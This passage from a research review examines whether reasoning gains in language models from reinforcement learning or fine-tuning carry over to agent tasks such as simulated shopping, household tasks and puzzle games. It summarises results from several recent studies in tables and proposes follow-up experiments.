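The paper prints an average of 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0. Of the other reasoning tests, the planning questions are the closest to sequential tasks, and fine-tuning did slightly better on them. But the model only answers questions about plans and never carries one out. Fine-tuning also cut the score on a test of following instructions from 69 to 42, which could matter a lot for an agent whose harness accepts only one reply format.

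In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on artificial logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives facts and rules about made-up properties, and the model must pick which of four statements follows from them. They measured how training affected performance on new puzzles and on eight mathematics and science tests.

| Training | New logic puzzles | Mathematics and science |
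|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 49.4% |
| Fine-tuning on correct proofs | 97% | 24.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, random reward | 32% | 48.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for format only | 37% | 49.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for correct answers | 90% | 55.7% |

The benefit carried over only when the reward depended on correct answers. With deeper proofs and longer training, the mathematics and science score reached 60.1%. The fine-tuned model was better at the puzzles but much worse at everything else. It was trained on short proofs that a program had found and written in fixed sentences, so it may have learned to reason too briefly for other problems. Huan and colleagues' model, which imitated a language model's fuller solutions, did improve on other reasoning tests.

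Even gains from reinforcement learning do not always carry over to other tasks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better and the other got worse.

To explain this, Cheng and colleagues treat a reply as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model's probabilities for each strategy, $M$ the strategies that work on a new task, and $S$ the strategies that training supports most strongly for tasks resembling it. In their simplified model, the probability of choosing a working strategy after long training is

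$$\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}.$$

Suppose a problem is missing facts, and the original model calculates immediately 60% of the time, searches first 30% of the time and guesses 10% of the time, but only searching works. Training that supported only calculating would cut the chance of searching from 30% to 0, while training that supported calculating and searching equally would raise it to 0.3/0.9, or 33%. Training on problems that always include the facts could therefore make a model worse at finding them. This example extends the theory to acting, but Cheng and colleagues report their results by subject (mathematics, coding, knowledge, planning and general abilities), not by whether the model has to interact with anything.

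*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to expect reasoning training to have narrow effects. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, models' preferred next token changed at only 1% to 4% of positions. The new choice was nearly always among the original model's top five, and the changes fell mostly where the original model was uncertain. Substituting the trained model's choice at just those positions reproduced its accuracy exactly, but this is less informative than the small number of changes, because the substitution necessarily reproduces the trained model's own reply. If training mainly settles close decisions within a mathematical solution, it may do little for decisions that never come up there, such as whether to open another document.

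### Tests that require acting

Huan and colleagues and Wang, Wang and colleagues tested their models only on separate questions. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, did test whether mathematics training helps a model act. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, either alone or with three puzzle games, then tested it on two tasks it had not trained on. ALFWorld is a simulated household, and WebShop is a simulated online shop that gives partial credit for a product that meets some of the requirements.

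| Training | ALFWorld: success | WebShop: score | WebShop: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 8.3 | 0.9% |
| Mathematics | 11.6% | 21.8 | 0.5% |
| Mathematics and games, reward at the end | 11.0% | 32.8 | 0.6% |
| Mathematics and games, reward for each move | 16.1% | 42.0 | 1.3% |

Mathematics training improved two of the three measures, but the model almost never bought exactly the right product. Some of the improvement may come from better formatting. Before this training, the model scored 7% on a science test with four options per question, below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its replies probably contained no valid answer.

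Training on tool use seems to teach models something that reasoning problems don't. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model trained on hard reasoning problems but not on tool use. After both models received the same introductory agent training, it did substantially worse than a Qwen model on most agent tests. Adding records of tool use to its earlier training closed much of the gap. The two models differ in other ways, but the improvement from adding the records doesn't depend on that comparison. The version with the added records also trained more stably and reached a higher level in later reinforcement learning.

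Training a model to act does not always help it with new tasks either. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained coding agents on easy problems and saw gains of 4.8 percentage points on medium problems and 3.6 on hard ones. But when Yuan and colleagues trained a model as a customer-service agent for airlines and shops, rewarding it only at the end of each task, its success rate in telecoms fell from 20% to 14%. Most researchers still train and test agents on similar tasks, according to both *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) and *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026).

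### From games to mathematics

Training on games can also improve scores on reasoning tests. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), language models played tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against copies of themselves. The only reward was the result of each game. Qwen3-4B-Base's average on eight mathematics and science tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the training included no such problems. Imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7%.

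Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for reasoning patterns shared between games and mathematics. Late in training, the model under study reasoned case by case in 72% of its games and 71% of its mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which makes sense because few mathematics problems involve a gamble.

The gain was much smaller for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which could already reason well. Its score rose only from 60.4% to 61.8%. Games may therefore teach a base model to write out careful reasoning, which a reasoning model already does.

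The results on unfamiliar games support this explanation. Game training raised the 4B model's win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash from 8% to 32% in Snake and from 0.2% to 99.8% in a dice game called Pig. But the ordinary chat version of the model, without that training, won 25% of games in Snake and 98% in Pig, so most of the improvement did not require practice at games. The base model also won less often than random play at tic-tac-toe and poker, so it probably made many invalid moves.

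### Missing facts and mistakes in the history

An episode differs from a question in several ways at once, and each of them could explain why reasoning gains fail to carry over.

If a model fails because it lacks information, it should succeed once the harness supplies the facts. *GSM-Agent* largely confirms this for school mathematics. But when Kimi K2 had to keep searching, it found every document far more often, yet its accuracy hardly improved. To find out why, researchers could have the harness add any missing documents late in a failing episode. If the model still failed, the problem would be its use of a long and cluttered history.

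A model's own actions also determine its later inputs. If its earlier mistakes cause later failures, replacing the history with an error-free one that leads to the same state should restore accuracy. Sinha and colleagues tested this in the running-sum task and found that earlier mistakes made new ones more likely, except in reasoning models. Practice at acting can reduce this weakness. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that multi-turn reinforcement learning improved their models' recovery from errors.

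The effect of irreversible mistakes is harder to assess because none of these experiments changes only whether a mistake can be undone. In Kaesberg and colleagues' grid puzzles, letting models undo moves helped several weaker models only slightly and made the strongest one worse. This suggests that irreversibility is not the main problem, but an undo button helps only a model that notices its mistakes. A stricter test would have the harness take back every fatal move and ask the model to choose again. If success barely rose, irreversibility would not be the main cause.

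### Late rewards and missing checks

In most tasks, the model gets no feedback on whether each step was right, and the reward arrives only at the end. The late reward mainly makes credit assignment harder during training, so it can't explain why a model with fixed weights fails in its first episode. The lack of feedback on each step also matters during use, because a model that can't recognise a bad step can't correct it or choose the best of several candidates.

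Yuan and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding a 4B model during training. The first rewarded only a finished game. The second estimated the value of each position by having the model play on from it three times. The third used a program to find the best moves and gave 1 point for choosing one of them, 0 for any other legal move and −1 for an invalid one. The table shows the share of games each model then won without help.

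| Training reward | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Result of the game | 12% | 29% | 4% |
| Estimated value of each position | 7% | 0% | 3% |
| Program checks each move | 28% | 81% | 33% |
| The checking program itself | 100% | 100% | 79% |

A reliable check on every move helped a great deal, but rough estimates at every move did worse than a single reward at the end, so the accuracy of feedback matters as well as its timing. In Sokoban, randomly flipping 20% of the program's judgements of legal moves cut success from 28% to 15%. The methods also used different amounts of computation, so the comparison between them isn't exact.

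This experiment does not separate the two causes, because the program both judged each move and rewarded it immediately. Another experiment could withhold the program's judgements until the end of the episode and then give them all at once. If training worked as well as before, the delay itself would not matter. A checker could also advise a model with fixed weights while it plays. If the model's moves improved, the lack of a check would be at least part of the problem during use.

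### Chance and translation into text

A correct answer on an exam always earns the mark, but in a game of chance, luck can make a good move lose or a bad one win, so we have to look at the average result. In Minesweeper, for example, even the checking program sometimes has to guess, and it wins only 79% of its games. The trained model wins 33%, about two-fifths of the program's rate.

One can test whether chance is the difficulty by comparing models' choices on the same map with and without slipping. Scoring each action by its Q-value keeps luck from affecting the result. Square 4 of Frozen Lake is a useful test because the best move there is "down" on firm ice but "left" on slippery ice. A model that chooses "down" in both cases is planning as if the ice were firm. If models chose equally well with and without slipping, chance would not explain their poor results.

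Translating a situation into text can also lead to poor decisions. The text may omit something, so that two different situations look the same, or it may be complete but hard for the model to read. A program can check for omissions by trying to reconstruct the state from the text. If it succeeds, researchers can describe the same states in several complete ways and see whether the model's actions change. In Lv and colleagues' maze results, fine-tuning had almost no effect when the model received the numbers as text, which points to a reading problem.

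Models may also become too dependent on one kind of description. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that adding small amounts of irrelevant information to the state descriptions made agents more robust in other environments. How well the skills carried over depended on how much information the descriptions contained and how much planning the training task required.

### Will the gap close by itself?

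A simpler explanation is that researchers tested weak models in poor conditions, and the gap will close as models improve. *GSM-Agent* partly supports this. DeepSeek-R1 scored almost zero because it expected a different format for tool calls, and Claude Opus scored 4% because it often asked the user for the missing facts. The researchers left both out of the main comparison. Search conditions also had a large effect. With a database one-sixteenth the size, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 25% to 54% and o3 from 68% to 80%. With a weaker search engine, o3 fell to 56%. The limit of 4,096 tokens probably mattered less, since GPT-5 averaged only about 600 tokens per round.

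Token limits can hide ability in other tests, however. Wang, Wang and colleagues had to raise theirs from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens for their deepest logic puzzles, because shorter replies would have ended before the answer. They also argue that trouble with long chains of reasoning is not built into the design of language models. The number of training steps $T$ needed to reach 90% accuracy grew with the depth $D$ of the proof as

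$$T\propto D^{\gamma},$$

with $\gamma$ between 1.05 for the simplest logic and 2.60 for the richest. Doubling the depth therefore took two to six times as many steps, which is expensive but far from impossible. Training did not remove the limit altogether, as accuracy fell to chance at about three times the depth the models had trained on. These puzzles also supply every fact in advance, so they test long reasoning but not acting.

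The strongest evidence for this view comes from ARC-AGI-3, where a better harness brought one model close to the maximum score and newer models have since reached it. But a harness that preserves a model's reasoning and checks its theories against past moves removes some of the obstacles described above, so its success doesn't rule them out.

Improvement in agents is not evidence that reasoning gains carry over, because developers now train their models on agent tasks as well. A direct test would measure how well a model acts before and after extra mathematics training, with nothing else changed. Yuan and colleagues ran this test, but only on a small base model. Repeating it with a strong model that already follows instructions reliably would show how much of any gain comes from better reasoning rather than better formatting.
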